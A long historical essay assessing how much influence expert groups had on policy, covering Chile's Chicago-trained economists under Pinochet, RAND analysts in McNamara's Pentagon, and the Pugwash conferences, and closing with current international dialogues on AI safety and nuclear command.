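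In October 2019 more than a million Chileans protested against inequality, and typical graffiti read "Bye, Chicago". Voters rejected two proposed replacements for Pinochet's constitution, in 2022 and 2023.

### The moral objection

The regime killed 3,197 people, according to the official count Montes cites. It held at least 40,000 political prisoners and tortured or mistreated most of them. It closed Congress and censored the press. The economists joined this government and used its power to impose cuts on people who had no vote and could not safely strike or protest. *New York Times* columnist Anthony Lewis suggested in 1975 that the repression might be connected to an economic policy that no free society would accept.

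Bunk's *Neoliberal Economists Like Milton Friedman Cheered On Augusto Pinochet's Dictatorship* goes further and accuses the economists of embracing the repression. In a letter to Pinochet, Friedman did call him "extremely wise" for the steps he had taken to reverse socialism. De Castro said in 1976 that only an authoritarian government could guarantee a person's effective freedom.

Friedman replied that he did not approve of the junta and had called it unfree. He had also visited the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and nobody had protested. He argued that sound economic advice would help ordinary Chileans and make democracy more likely, and that military juntas gave up power more often than communist governments did. Gary Becker, another Chicago economist, defended his former students more bluntly, calling their willingness to work for "a cruel dictator" one of the best things that had happened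 to Chile.

Friedman's point about the Soviet Union is a fair reply to critics who objected only to his visit to Chile. It is a weak defense of de Castro, who was a minister for seven years. *Le leader des Chicago Boys* (Larrouqué 2026) ranks him among the dictatorship's leading civilians. Chile returned to democracy, but Argentina, Uruguay and Brazil ended military rule earlier without such thorough market reforms. Becker's defense depends on the claim that the reforms could not have been adopted by consent, but elected governments elsewhere in Latin America later adopted many of them.

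### Applying the four checks

By 1970 the economists had the training, the faculty and most of the program, but it took the 1973 coup to get their policies adopted. Friedman's remark that governments in a crisis use the ideas lying around fits the events of 1975, but it omits that the military had removed everyone who could have voted those ideas down.

Argentina is an imperfect comparison. In the 1960s Chicago helped run a similar program for the University of Cuyo, whose graduates never took over economic policy as a group. The armed forces seized power in 1976 and appointed a free-market economy minister, and a Chicago graduate ran the central bank. But the generals would not accept mass unemployment or sell the largest state companies, so the reforms went much less far than in Chile. Even a dictatorship with Chicago-trained officials would not carry out the full program unless its rulers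 wanted it.

The Chilean economists' influence on policy is better documented than that of any of the American movements. Their plan survives, and several of the men who wrote it carried it out as ministers. It closely resembles what they had offered Alessandri three years earlier, so they did not invent it to please the generals.

The influence of the conglomerates is the strongest rival explanation for the content of the reforms. Manuel Cruzat, who helped outline El Ladrillo, led one of the two conglomerates that gained most, and Lüders was an executive at the other. Their influence can explain who bought the state's companies, and perhaps why the sales went so fast, but it explains less about the tariff cuts, which many established industrialists fought.

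The training mostly determined what the dictatorship did with the economy once gradualism had failed. Much of Latin America turned to freer markets about a decade later, so Chile would probably have done so anyway, but more slowly and with more compromise. Without the coup, the American government's funding would most likely have produced only a good economics department and a few central bankers.

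## Moving RAND analysts into the Pentagon

The RAND Corporation's civilian analysts, in Santa Monica, California, worked for the American armed forces from the start, whereas the Chilean economists spent years outside government before entering it after a coup. In 1961 the new secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, brought several RAND analysts to Washington to help him decide which weapons to buy.

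### RAND and systems analysis

The Air Force set up RAND in 1946, as a project inside an aircraft company, to keep civilian scientists working on its problems after the Second World War. RAND became an independent nonprofit two years later, but the Air Force still paid for most of its work in the 1950s. In an anniversary booklet, RAND (1996) recalls that the founders wanted the staff to have access to the Air Force at every level and as much freedom as possible to choose their research. RAND's staff now also study AI.

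RAND's best-known method was systems analysis, which compares the costs and results of different ways of reaching an objective under a range of assumptions. It grew out of wartime operations research, which mostly studied how to use equipment the forces already had, such as how many ships to put in a convoy. A systems analyst might ask which ships to build for a war ten years away, or whether convoys were the right way to supply an army.

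### Wohlstetter's air-base study

In 1951 the Air Staff, the planners at Air Force headquarters, asked RAND where to put overseas bases for the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which would carry out a nuclear attack. Most of SAC's new bombers could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back without refueling. RAND assigned the question to Albert Wohlstetter, who had trained as a mathematical logician.

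The Air Force had treated this as a problem of delivering bombs cheaply, which seemed to favor bases near the Soviet Union. In *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) considered a bomber force that could make more than two and a half times as many strikes from overseas as from the United States. But they pointed out that the value of this advantage depended on how the campaign unfolded, since extra strikes in the second week are worth little if the first day decides the war.

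In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) considered four distances together: from a base to its targets, to the best entry points through Soviet defenses, to its own supplies, and to the places from which the enemy could attack it. A base close to the Soviet Union was also close to Soviet bombers, so its crews would have little warning of an attack. Wohlstetter therefore asked how much of SAC would survive if the Soviets struck first. Planners who assumed the bombers would still be there when the war began had no reason to ask this.

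His team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases mainly to refuel them, so that fewer aircraft would be on the ground where an attack could easily reach them. Refueling every bomber in the air would have been even safer, but it required a large and expensive fleet of tankers.

The team had the support of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, who asked RAND to speed up the work in 1952. According to RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), the analysts finished the first phase in 1953, issued a summary, and briefed it extensively to the Air Staff and the commands. An Air Staff committee wrote its own analysis by September, and the Air Force adopted the main recommendation that autumn. The full report did not come out until April 1954, so the Air Force must have based its decision mainly on the briefings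 and the summary.

### Protecting the bombers at home

The 1956 report extended the argument to bases in the United States and to the missiles the Soviets were expected to have by 1960 or 1961. RAND concluded that a well-planned surprise attack could prevent any sizable American retaliation, and that a bigger bomber force would not solve the problem.

Suppose a country keeps 400 bombers on ten unprotected airfields, and one bomb destroys everything on an airfield. An enemy needs ten bombs to destroy the force. If the country buys 400 more bombers and parks them on the same airfields, the enemy still needs ten. If it spreads the original 400 over 40 airfields, the enemy needs 40 bombs, and radar crews are more likely to notice the larger raid in time.

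RAND added that a large, unprotected force could provoke an attack, because an enemy who could win only by striking first would have a strong reason to do so. Its analysts also criticized official war games in which the United States always retaliated. These games fixed the amount of warning in advance and routed the Soviet bombers through American defenses instead of around them.

The analysts proposed about fifty measures, including more radar, faster takeoffs, spare airfields and shelters. They put the cost at roughly 5 percent of planned spending on SAC and its defense, and asked for an immediate commitment of less than $60 million. They took no position on how many bombers the Air Force should have and called the report a study of "how best to spend whatever budget is chosen". The Air Force found the report easier to accept because it didn't recommend cutting any aircraft.

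The danger turned out to be smaller than the analysts feared. They believed they were using cautious estimates of Soviet strength, but by 1961 the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of intercontinental missiles. Their measures were still worth taking, because they cost little and nobody could then estimate the threat well.

### The Whiz Kids and the defense budget

McNamara came from the Ford Motor Company and knew little about nuclear weapons. During the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy had accused the government of letting the Soviets get ahead in missiles. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara said he learned only later that the Air Force and the CIA had made separate estimates of the missile balance. He needed advisers who could check the services' figures.

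McNamara made Charles Hitch, the head of RAND's economics department, the Pentagon's comptroller. Alain Enthoven, a young economist who had left RAND in 1960, worked under Hitch and later ran a separate Systems Analysis Office. Henry Rowen, Wohlstetter's coauthor, took a post in the Pentagon's international office, and William Kaufmann advised McNamara on nuclear strategy. These men already knew each other's work. In *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959) thank Hitch, Enthoven and Kaufmann, among other colleagues, for advice.

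Journalists and officers called the new civilians the Whiz Kids. American Heritage reports that they made enemies through their youth, their methods and an occasional lack of tact. Many officers resented being told what they needed by economists who had never commanded troops.

Hitch's main reform was the planning, programming and budgeting system, which he introduced in 1961. Until then, each service had drawn up its own budget under headings such as procurement, construction and personnel, which showed what the secretary was buying but not what it was for. The Air Force's Minuteman missiles and the Navy's Polaris submarines had the same purpose, yet nobody had to compare them.

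The new system had three steps. In planning, officials decided what the forces had to be able to do and studied different ways of doing it. In programming, they grouped the chosen forces by mission, regardless of which service owned them, and listed their numbers and costs for years ahead. In budgeting, they turned the next year of that program into a budget request to Congress. McNamara personally approved any large change to the five-year program.

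His *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written for the 1968 budget, contains a comparison of this kind. It gives the ten-year cost, in millions of dollars, of each thousand pounds of missile payload:

| Payload counted | Minuteman II | Polaris A-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in the inventory | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Only what is on alert and reliable | 6.2 | 31.8 |
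| Only what survives a light Soviet attack | 6.9 | 31.8 |
| Only what survives a heavy Soviet attack | 62.0 | 31.8 |

Minuteman has the lower purchase price, but its silos stay in one place, while submarines are hard to find. The figures imply that about 90 percent of the Minuteman payload would survive the light attack (6.2 ÷ 6.9) and 10 percent the heavy one (6.2 ÷ 62.0). Minuteman remains cheaper until an attack destroys about four-fifths of it, because 6.2 ÷ 31.8 is roughly 0.2. The comparison puts Wohlstetter's question about the air bases in terms of cost.

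Paul Hammond, a RAND political scientist, wrote in 1968 that few of the techniques were new. The important change was in how officials combined them, which meant that a decision about this year's spending had to take account of its effects four or five years later. Congress kept appropriating money under the old headings. In *Program Budgeting*, Novick (1962) admitted that the traditional fiscal process was "relatively unchanged" after the first two years.

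### How many warheads were enough

McNamara needed an argument for refusing the services' requests for more nuclear weapons. His staff used a test called assured destruction, which required the United States to be able to destroy the Soviet Union as a society even after a Soviet surprise attack. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith, includes estimates of what American retaliation would do, based on warheads that each have the force of a million tons of TNT.

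| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% |

The first 100 warheads destroy 59 percent of industry, and the second 100 add 13 percentage points. Going from 400 to 800 adds only one point, because the largest cities hold much of the industry and the remaining targets are small and scattered. An officer who asked for another 400 warheads therefore had to explain what they would deter that the first 400 would not.

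McNamara had to decide how much destruction was enough, because the table does not determine it. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the book gives the threshold as 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry, and quotes Enthoven and Smith's description of it as a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense". By interpolation from the table, 20 percent of the population takes about 180 delivered warheads and 25 percent about 290, so moving from the bottom to the top of McNamara's range could raise the requirement by more than half. At one point, Pentagon officials also used a stricter test for industry, the destruction of more than two-thirds.

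Even the higher figure was far below what the United States had. In his 1967 "Mutual Deterrence" speech, McNamara said American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons and that 400 would be enough if they reached their targets. The calculation helped him resist additions to the force, but he did not use it to make deep cuts.

In the memorandum to Johnson, he recommended keeping Minuteman at 1,000 missiles. He refused the Joint Chiefs' request for $333 million for devices to help Polaris missiles get past Soviet defenses, and proposed fewer bomber crews than they wanted, to save about $1 billion over five years. But he also recommended missiles that carried several warheads each. The limit applied only to missiles, and the number of American warheads rose steeply in the 1970s.

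Politics could also override the analysis. Enthoven's office found that a great many Americans would die in a nuclear war whether the country had no missile defense, defenses around 25 cities or defenses around 52. In the 1967 speech, McNamara argued against a large system aimed at the Soviet Union, then announced a small one aimed at China. President Johnson was under pressure from Congress and the Joint Chiefs to build something.

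### The war plan

Assured destruction was a test for deciding how many weapons to buy and did not determine SAC's targets. In his 1961 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, McNamara had rejected a force that could only destroy cities. He argued that deterrence might fail and that the country needed to be able to strike Soviet military forces too. He made a similar case in public in 1962, then put more emphasis on assured destruction as the services used his earlier argument to justify larger forces.

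McNamara's speeches changed much more than the targets in the actual war plan, which military officers wrote. *335 Million Dead* (2019) describes a declassified 1964 review of the plan. The review listed about 1,000 installations connected with delivering nuclear weapons. The bombers and missiles on alert would attack three-quarters of these, along with 199 Soviet cities of at least 50,000 people. The review put casualties from this attack at 37 percent of the Soviet population, which William Burr (2023) calculates as about 80 million people. An attack by the full force would kill an estimated 212 million people, including Chinese.

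The alert force alone would thus have well exceeded the 20 to 25 percent that McNamara later called sufficient, and would also have attacked military targets that he left out of his test. The analysts had much more influence over the budget, which went through their offices, than over targeting, which officers in Omaha still controlled.

### Vietnam and the civilian agencies

Systems analysis works best when people agree on the objective and can measure progress toward it. Engineers could calculate the damage from a nuclear blast, but in Vietnam commanders measured progress by counting enemy dead, and officers who knew that their superiors wanted high numbers had good reason to report them. RAND's research there had the same problem. Leon Gouré, who ran its interviews with captured Viet Cong, told officials that bombing was breaking the enemy's morale, but colleagues who read the same interviews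 concluded that it was not.

Enthoven and Smith argued that the Pentagon had used too little systems analysis in Vietnam. Some evidence supports them. Enthoven's office found that enemy forces started most of the fighting and could therefore limit their own losses, so sending more American troops would not wear them down. The commanders did not change their strategy. So systems analysis could expose a bad plan, but the analysts had no authority over the war, and McNamara, who did, had already helped to escalate it.

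In August 1965, President Johnson was impressed enough by the Pentagon's budgeting system to order the rest of the government to copy it. The Public Interest (1966) reports that all departments and most agencies first used the system for their spending plans in May 1966. The Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971.

Hitch could draw on more than a decade of RAND studies and on people who had written them. Most civilian agencies had neither, so their staff filled in the new forms and then negotiated the budget as before. The agencies' aims were also harder to compare. A health department can estimate the cost of preventing a death from cancer, but it cannot calculate how many prevented deaths are worth as much as a better school.

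Two of RAND's own economists, Roland McKean and James Schlesinger, wrote about the dangers of centralized control in 1963 and 1964. McKean had written a book on defense economics with Hitch, and Schlesinger later became secretary of defense. According to Acquisition Talk's *The issue of centralized control in defense budgeting* (2019), McKean feared that officials would suppress alternatives and neglect uncertainty. *How DoD policy-making became over-simplified* (2020), on the same site, quotes a warning that a five-year plan can become "an instrument of control", because managers who try to direct everything in detail have to simplify their decisions and make the plan hard to change.

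The Pentagon kept the system, adding the word "execution" to its name in 2003. *Reform of the PPBS and Management Control* (Jones and McCaffery, 2005) reports that it governed more than $400 billion of spending a year.

### Applying the four checks

Historians disagree about how much these analysts mattered. In *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), the journalist Fred Kaplan describes a small group, most of them from RAND, whose ideas shaped American nuclear strategy for decades. Bruce Kuklick, a historian of ideas, argues in *Blind Oracles* (2006) that such experts mostly justified decisions that officials had already made. The Independent Institute's reviewer thinks the book destroys many common beliefs about how much academic thought matters to policymakers.

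The timing supports Kaplan's account of the budget and Kuklick's account of the missile force. Enthoven and Rowen (1961) wrote *Defense Planning and Organization* while still at RAND, so the analysts had worked out much of their approach before they took office. But McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles in late 1964, after the Air Force had asked for far more, and didn't publish the table of warheads until 1968. His staff had made similar calculations earlier, but the figure of 1,000 doesn't follow from the table, and the political scientist Desmond Ball concluded that McNamara chose a number he thought Congress and the Air Force would accept.

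The civilian agencies received the same procedure but no experienced analysts, and it soon failed there. This suggests that the people Hitch brought with him mattered more than the forms they designed, although the method was also easier to apply to defense.

Documents connect the analysts to decisions more clearly than in most of the earlier cases. The same names appear on RAND reports and on lists of Pentagon officials, and McNamara's memorandums use their reasoning. RAND's influence on the air bases is less clear. Its 1956 report lists several studies that had found SAC vulnerable, including an air defense study that the Air Force's own Air Defense Command finished in February 1953, just before RAND issued its summary. SAC's commander, Curtis LeMay, was already planning to rely less on overseas bases. Wohlstetter was not the only one to see the danger, but he probably made the Air Force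 act sooner and gave it a cheaper solution.

The strongest rival explanation for the budget reform is that McNamara would have taken control even without the RAND analysts. *The History of the Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1947–1961* notes that he inherited the Defense Reorganization Act of 1958 from President Eisenhower and recognized how far he could use it. Stanford Graduate School of Business's summary of Enthoven and Smith's book says he arrived convinced that the secretary, not the services, should judge military needs. The law gave him the authority to overrule generals, but he needed the analysts' figures to defend his decisions. Without the analysts, he would probably still have centralized the budget, but he would have had more trouble explaining to Congress why 1,000 missiles were enough.

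## Pugwash and talks between scientists of rival states

Unlike RAND, whose analysts worked for one government, the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, who discussed nuclear weapons in private and then reported to officials at home. Pugwash and its longtime secretary general, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. People worried about AI have proposed copying the conferences, whose influence is harder to establish than their reputation suggests. In a book on the organization, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) refer to its "modest impact on world politics", and Christiansen takes part in Pugwash himself.

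### How the conferences worked

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was much larger than planned. Its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The following year the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto, which Albert Einstein and nine others also signed, asking scientists to meet and discuss the danger. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries did so in July 1957 in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton.

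Eaton paid for three of the first five conferences (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse 2018, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*). But he was a friend of the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and Americans came to see his campaigning as pro-Soviet. The scientists cut ties with him to protect their claim to be neutral. By October 1960, some of them were explaining his past contributions in a letter to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Sachse 2020, *Patronage Impossible*).

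Pugwash's independence left it short of money. The American group thought it needed $50,000 for 1963, worth roughly $410,000 in 2019, but in most years it had about half that. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, takes these figures from a review by the historian Paul Rubinson. The Ford Foundation did not give substantial help until the mid-1960s.

A small Continuing Committee chose who was invited to Pugwash conferences. Pugwash had no membership, and a scientist invited one year could not count on an invitation the next. Delegates read each other's papers in advance and argued about them for three to five days, on the understanding that they would not tell outsiders who had said what. The committee set aside small rooms for unplanned meetings and arranged banquets, picnics and walks on the beach. After each conference, it published a statement of general findings.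 By 1962 the annual conference had grown to 175 people.

### From a conversation to a government

Soviet and Chinese delegates had much better access to their governments than Western delegates did. They came because their governments considered them reliable, and officials briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterward. Western delegates could say what they liked, but their own governments often distrusted them, and many had little access to officials. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, call this difference both a source of tension and the organization's main asset, because it gave Western scientists a way to reach the Kremlin.

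The link to Washington improved when people close to power began to attend. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow went to the Moscow conference in late 1960, just before both joined President Kennedy's staff. Henry Kissinger also attended conferences before he entered government. A Soviet delegate's views could therefore reach an American president through one American participant, such as Wiesner.

State control made Soviet delegates useful for carrying messages, but it also made their statements unreliable evidence of what Soviet scientists thought. When a Soviet delegate agreed with an American, the American could not tell whether the delegate had changed his mind or was following instructions. The Soviet government saw Pugwash as a way to advance its interests, and some Western critics accused the scientists of unknowingly serving Soviet foreign policy. The Western leaders of Pugwash knew the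 risk and accepted it, because a Soviet scientist independent of the state would have had no one in power to report to.

### Seismic monitoring and the 1963 test ban

A ban on nuclear tests was already under discussion when Pugwash began. On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union offered to stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a moratorium began seven months later, after "many hurried tests." It lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

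Underground tests were the main technical obstacle to a treaty. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, while an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so scientists can usually tell them apart using instruments around the source. But when a tremor is weak, distant instruments can't record its first movement clearly enough to show the difference. The American government wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but Soviet leaders regarded such inspections as spying.

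Scientists from both blocs met officially in Geneva in 1958 and agreed that about 180 monitoring stations could detect most explosions above five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The consensus soon weakened. New American data suggested that explosions were harder to identify than the delegates had assumed, and the RAND physicist Albert Latter calculated that a country could muffle a bomb by setting it off in a large cavern.

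At the Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists suggested placing sealed automatic stations inside the nuclear powers' territory. These "black boxes" would record tremors without foreign staff having to live there. They would also make each inspection more likely to find a secret nuclear test, by reducing the number of unexplained tremors. Suppose distant instruments leave 100 tremors a year unexplained, one of which is a secret test. Seven inspections chosen at random have a 7 percent chance of finding it. If records from nearby stations can be used to rule out 80 of the other 99, seven inspections among the remaining 20 have a 35 percent chance.

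Three months later Khrushchev offered Kennedy three automatic stations and two or three inspections a year, the clearest sign that a Pugwash proposal reached a head of government. But the Americans wanted eight to ten inspections and later came down only to seven. An informal conversation had left the two sides further apart. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat that two to four would be enough, so he thought he had already met the American terms. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten.

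The governments then set the problem aside. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where countries could detect them from outside, and allowed them underground. It therefore needed no black boxes or inspectors. Admirers of the Pugwash scientists most often credit them with this treaty, but it did not use the specific idea they had contributed. The talks about that idea may still have helped keep negotiations alive.

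Kennedy and Khrushchev had other reasons to sign the treaty. They had come close to war over Cuba in October 1962, fallout frightened voters in many countries, and both militaries had just finished large series of tests. The treaty also let them keep testing underground, and the two superpowers carried out most of their tests after 1963. The magazine editor Norman Cousins provided another unofficial channel besides Pugwash, carrying messages between the two leaders from October 1962 until the treaty.

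### The argument against missile defenses

Pugwash has a stronger claim to have influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which limited systems for shooting down incoming missiles. In the early 1960s most people, including Soviet leaders, saw missile defenses as harmless. At the 1964 conference in Udaipur, India, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that these defenses could make war more likely.

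Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and one builds a defense that can stop 200. If its rival fires all 1,000, 800 get through, so the defense is almost useless. But if the country with the defense strikes first and destroys 800 of its rival's missiles, it can stop the remaining 200. Because the defense works best for a country that starts the war, the rival has a strong reason to build more missiles and, in a crisis, to fire them before they are destroyed.

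The Soviet scientists were skeptical at first, but the two sides kept discussing the subject at later conferences and in a smaller Soviet-American study group that grew out of Pugwash. Soviet participants such as the physicist Lev Artsimovich came to accept the argument and took it to officials. In June 1967 Robert McNamara made the same case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it because he thought a weapon that saved lives could not be the problem. Within about a year, the Soviet government had agreed to negotiate over both defenses and offensive missiles. The 1972 treaty allowed each country only two defended sites, with 100 interceptors per site.

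### Adler's and Evangelista's explanations

The political scientist Emanuel Adler credits an American group with the treaty. In the same 1992 special issue as Peter Haas's essay on epistemic communities, he argued that scientists and strategists at RAND, Harvard, MIT and elsewhere had worked out a new theory of arms control around 1960. They wanted rivals who both feared nuclear war to limit the weapons that made a first strike tempting, and no longer aimed mainly to abolish weapons. Members of the group took this theory into the Kennedy administration, and it spread to Moscow from there and through meetings with Soviet scientists. By the time negotiations began, Adler argued, both governments understood the problem in the same way. He saw Pugwash as a kind of "switchboard" that connected people, while the ideas came from the American group.

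Adler explains well where the theory came from. He is less convincing on why Soviet leaders accepted it, since a government may adopt its rival's vocabulary only to make bargaining easier. The same American experts opposed missiles with several warheads, but both countries deployed them.

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista, another political scientist, used Soviet archives, memoirs and interviews to trace what Soviet scientists told their leaders. He found that their influence depended heavily on who was in power. Scientists had few ways to reach the top, but a proposal that got there could quickly become policy because no legislature or independent press could block it. Evangelista calls this "the paradox of state strength". American scientists could reach far more officials, but any of those officials might face many opponents.

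The later history of seismic monitoring supports him, since the Soviet leadership changed much more than the technical case did. Soviet leaders had resisted foreign monitoring for decades after the black-box proposal failed. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and relied on Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had attended Pugwash conferences. In 1986 Velikhov helped arrange for American scientists, funded by a private environmental group, to set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site.

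Rubinson's review is more favorable to Pugwash than the skeptics are, but much of its evidence is testimony. As Karnofsky summarizes it, people closely involved in negotiating both treaties credited the conferences, and Gorbachev told Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views on nuclear weapons. Negotiators know things that documents leave out, but they may also be generous to old friends, and Gorbachev was speaking to the man who had run the organization for 14 years. Rubinson's research on the American group is less flattering. It describes a government that distrusted the scientists and donors who avoided them for fear of seeming soft on communism.

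### Applying the four checks

The timing fits the case for Pugwash's influence better on missile defenses than on the test ban. Ruina and Gell-Mann presented their paper four years before the Soviet government agreed to talks. But India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, was already calling for an end to nuclear tests in 1954, three years before the first Pugwash conference.

In 1972 the superpowers also signed an agreement on offensive missiles. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a 2022 case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks Pugwash had little or no influence on that agreement. The two governments therefore wanted a deal even where the scientists had achieved little. But they only froze the number of offensive launchers for five years, while giving up nearly all their planned defenses indefinitely. The scientists' argument may help explain the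 difference.

**The documentary record** is thin because the conferences relied on privacy. Members of the Continuing Committee preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and its minutes are often little more than an agenda. Kraft and Sachse doubt that historians can measure influence of this kind and would rather study Pugwash for other reasons. That is sensible for a historian, but a donor deciding whether to fund a similar conference still needs an estimate of that influence.

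Several causes other than Pugwash could explain the ABM Treaty. Missile defenses were expensive, and neither country had one that could stop a large attack. In 1969 the US Senate came within one vote of blocking the American system, so President Nixon may have traded away a system he was about to lose. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements served several aims at once, and that some of the treaty's supporters wanted disarmament, some wanted stability and some wanted an advantage over the other side. Some Soviet scientists also came to favor limits on defenses outside Pugwash. Andrei Sakharov, a weapons designer whose secret work kept him away from such meetings, urged Soviet leaders in 1967 to accept the American proposal for such limits.

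Rani considers it equally likely that the scientists' concerns mattered to Soviet leaders and that those leaders would have limited defenses even if the concerns hadn't convinced them. A reader replied that this fits poorly with calling the case a "big win". Another objected that a study of the most successful example cannot show how such talks usually turn out. Rani answered that a few large successes may account for most of the benefit, so it is worth knowing how large they can be.

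Pugwash most likely helped some influential Soviets see missile defense as a danger, which made a strict ABM Treaty easier to negotiate once both governments wanted one. Its contribution to the test ban was probably small. Given budgets of a few tens of thousands of dollars a year, even a slight increase in the chance of the ABM Treaty would have been worth the money. But governments could reverse the result. President George W. Bush decided to leave the treaty so that the United States could build limited defenses, as CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* recounts, and the treaty ended in 2002.

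### New dialogues about AI

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied this history to AI in a 2019 article, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* He argued that organized groups of experts can help bring about arms control, as they had with nuclear weapons. He also warned that complex military systems would have accidents even if a human nominally remained in control. Maas was writing about military weapons, several years before chatbots shifted the debate toward privately built general-purpose models.

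In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, some people called for a new Pugwash devoted to AI. The closest equivalent is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began that October and bring together senior Western and Chinese computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. By July 2025 they had met near Oxford and in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. In Beijing they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

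The dialogues have produced detailed joint statements and working relationships, but there is no good evidence yet that they have changed either government's policy. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment in 2022, before the dialogues began, so the agreement is not good evidence of the scientists' influence.

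Another effort that takes Pugwash as its model started in California in April 2026. More than 100 people from universities, governments, weapons laboratories and AI companies met at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. Shaw, Herzog and Potter, who helped organize the conference, write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that they want to agree on restraints before AI becomes part of nuclear planning or biological research. They have published seven principles and scheduled a second conference for April 2027. They report that several leading AI companies and some governments support continuing the process.

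Pugwash itself now works on AI. Carnegie Corporation's *US Pugwash* (2025) records a two-year grant for an organization that is "modernizing its work" under new leaders. On July 13, 2026, Pugwash gathered 20 specialists in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. Their report warned that a person who approves an AI system's recommendation may have no real control if the system also chose the information and left no time to question it. The workshop listed options, including limits on silent software updates and agreements not to attack nuclear command systems.

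From July 14 to 16 Pugwash helped run a much larger and more public event near Rome, which it describes in *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War*. More than 200 people attended, including Nobel laureates, religious leaders and experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They issued the Rome Declaration, in which they called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and for measures to stop AI systems from improving themselves automatically unless people can monitor and halt them.

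The declaration has no legal force. Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, quotes Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, who thinks its practical value "will depend on what follows". The declaration resembles the 1955 manifesto more than the conferences that came after, since its signatories were addressing the public rather than trying to persuade a rival government's advisers.

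The U.S. and Chinese governments have meanwhile opened their own channel. After President Trump met Xi, the United States announced on September 25, 2026, a line of communication for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. The announcement did not limit what either country may build. Governments could use the new channel to discuss scientists' proposals, though nothing published so far shows that scientists' talks led to it.

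### A general-purpose technology in private hands

Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) noted that nuclear arms control cannot serve as a direct model for AI, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a single weapon, and private companies do much of the work on it outside state-controlled military programs.

The first of these facts makes a treaty harder to write and check. The ABM Treaty covered interceptors, launchers and large radars, which take years to build and are visible to satellites. In 1983 American satellites detected a Soviet radar in Siberia that violated the treaty. Satellites can also photograph a data center, but the images don't show whether the computers inside are designing medicines, training a more capable model or planning a cyberattack. The same model may do all of these. Shaw and colleagues cite research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan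 Volpe, who found that restraint is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is important to both.

The workshop's participants therefore suggested several layers of rules for particular uses, from binding prohibitions to industry codes, instead of one treaty. They also recommended regulating military applications rather than all AI development. That is more practical, but it leaves out much of what worries AI safety researchers, who fear losing control of a system that nobody built as a weapon. The Rome Declaration addressed that danger three days later.

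Private ownership changes whom the scientists have to persuade. Artsimovich needed to convince a few men in the Kremlin, who controlled every Soviet missile. American and Chinese computer scientists who agree on a limit today must convince their governments, which must then get competing companies to obey it. Companies also know more about their newest models than officials do, and may have commercial reasons not to share that knowledge with a foreign rival.

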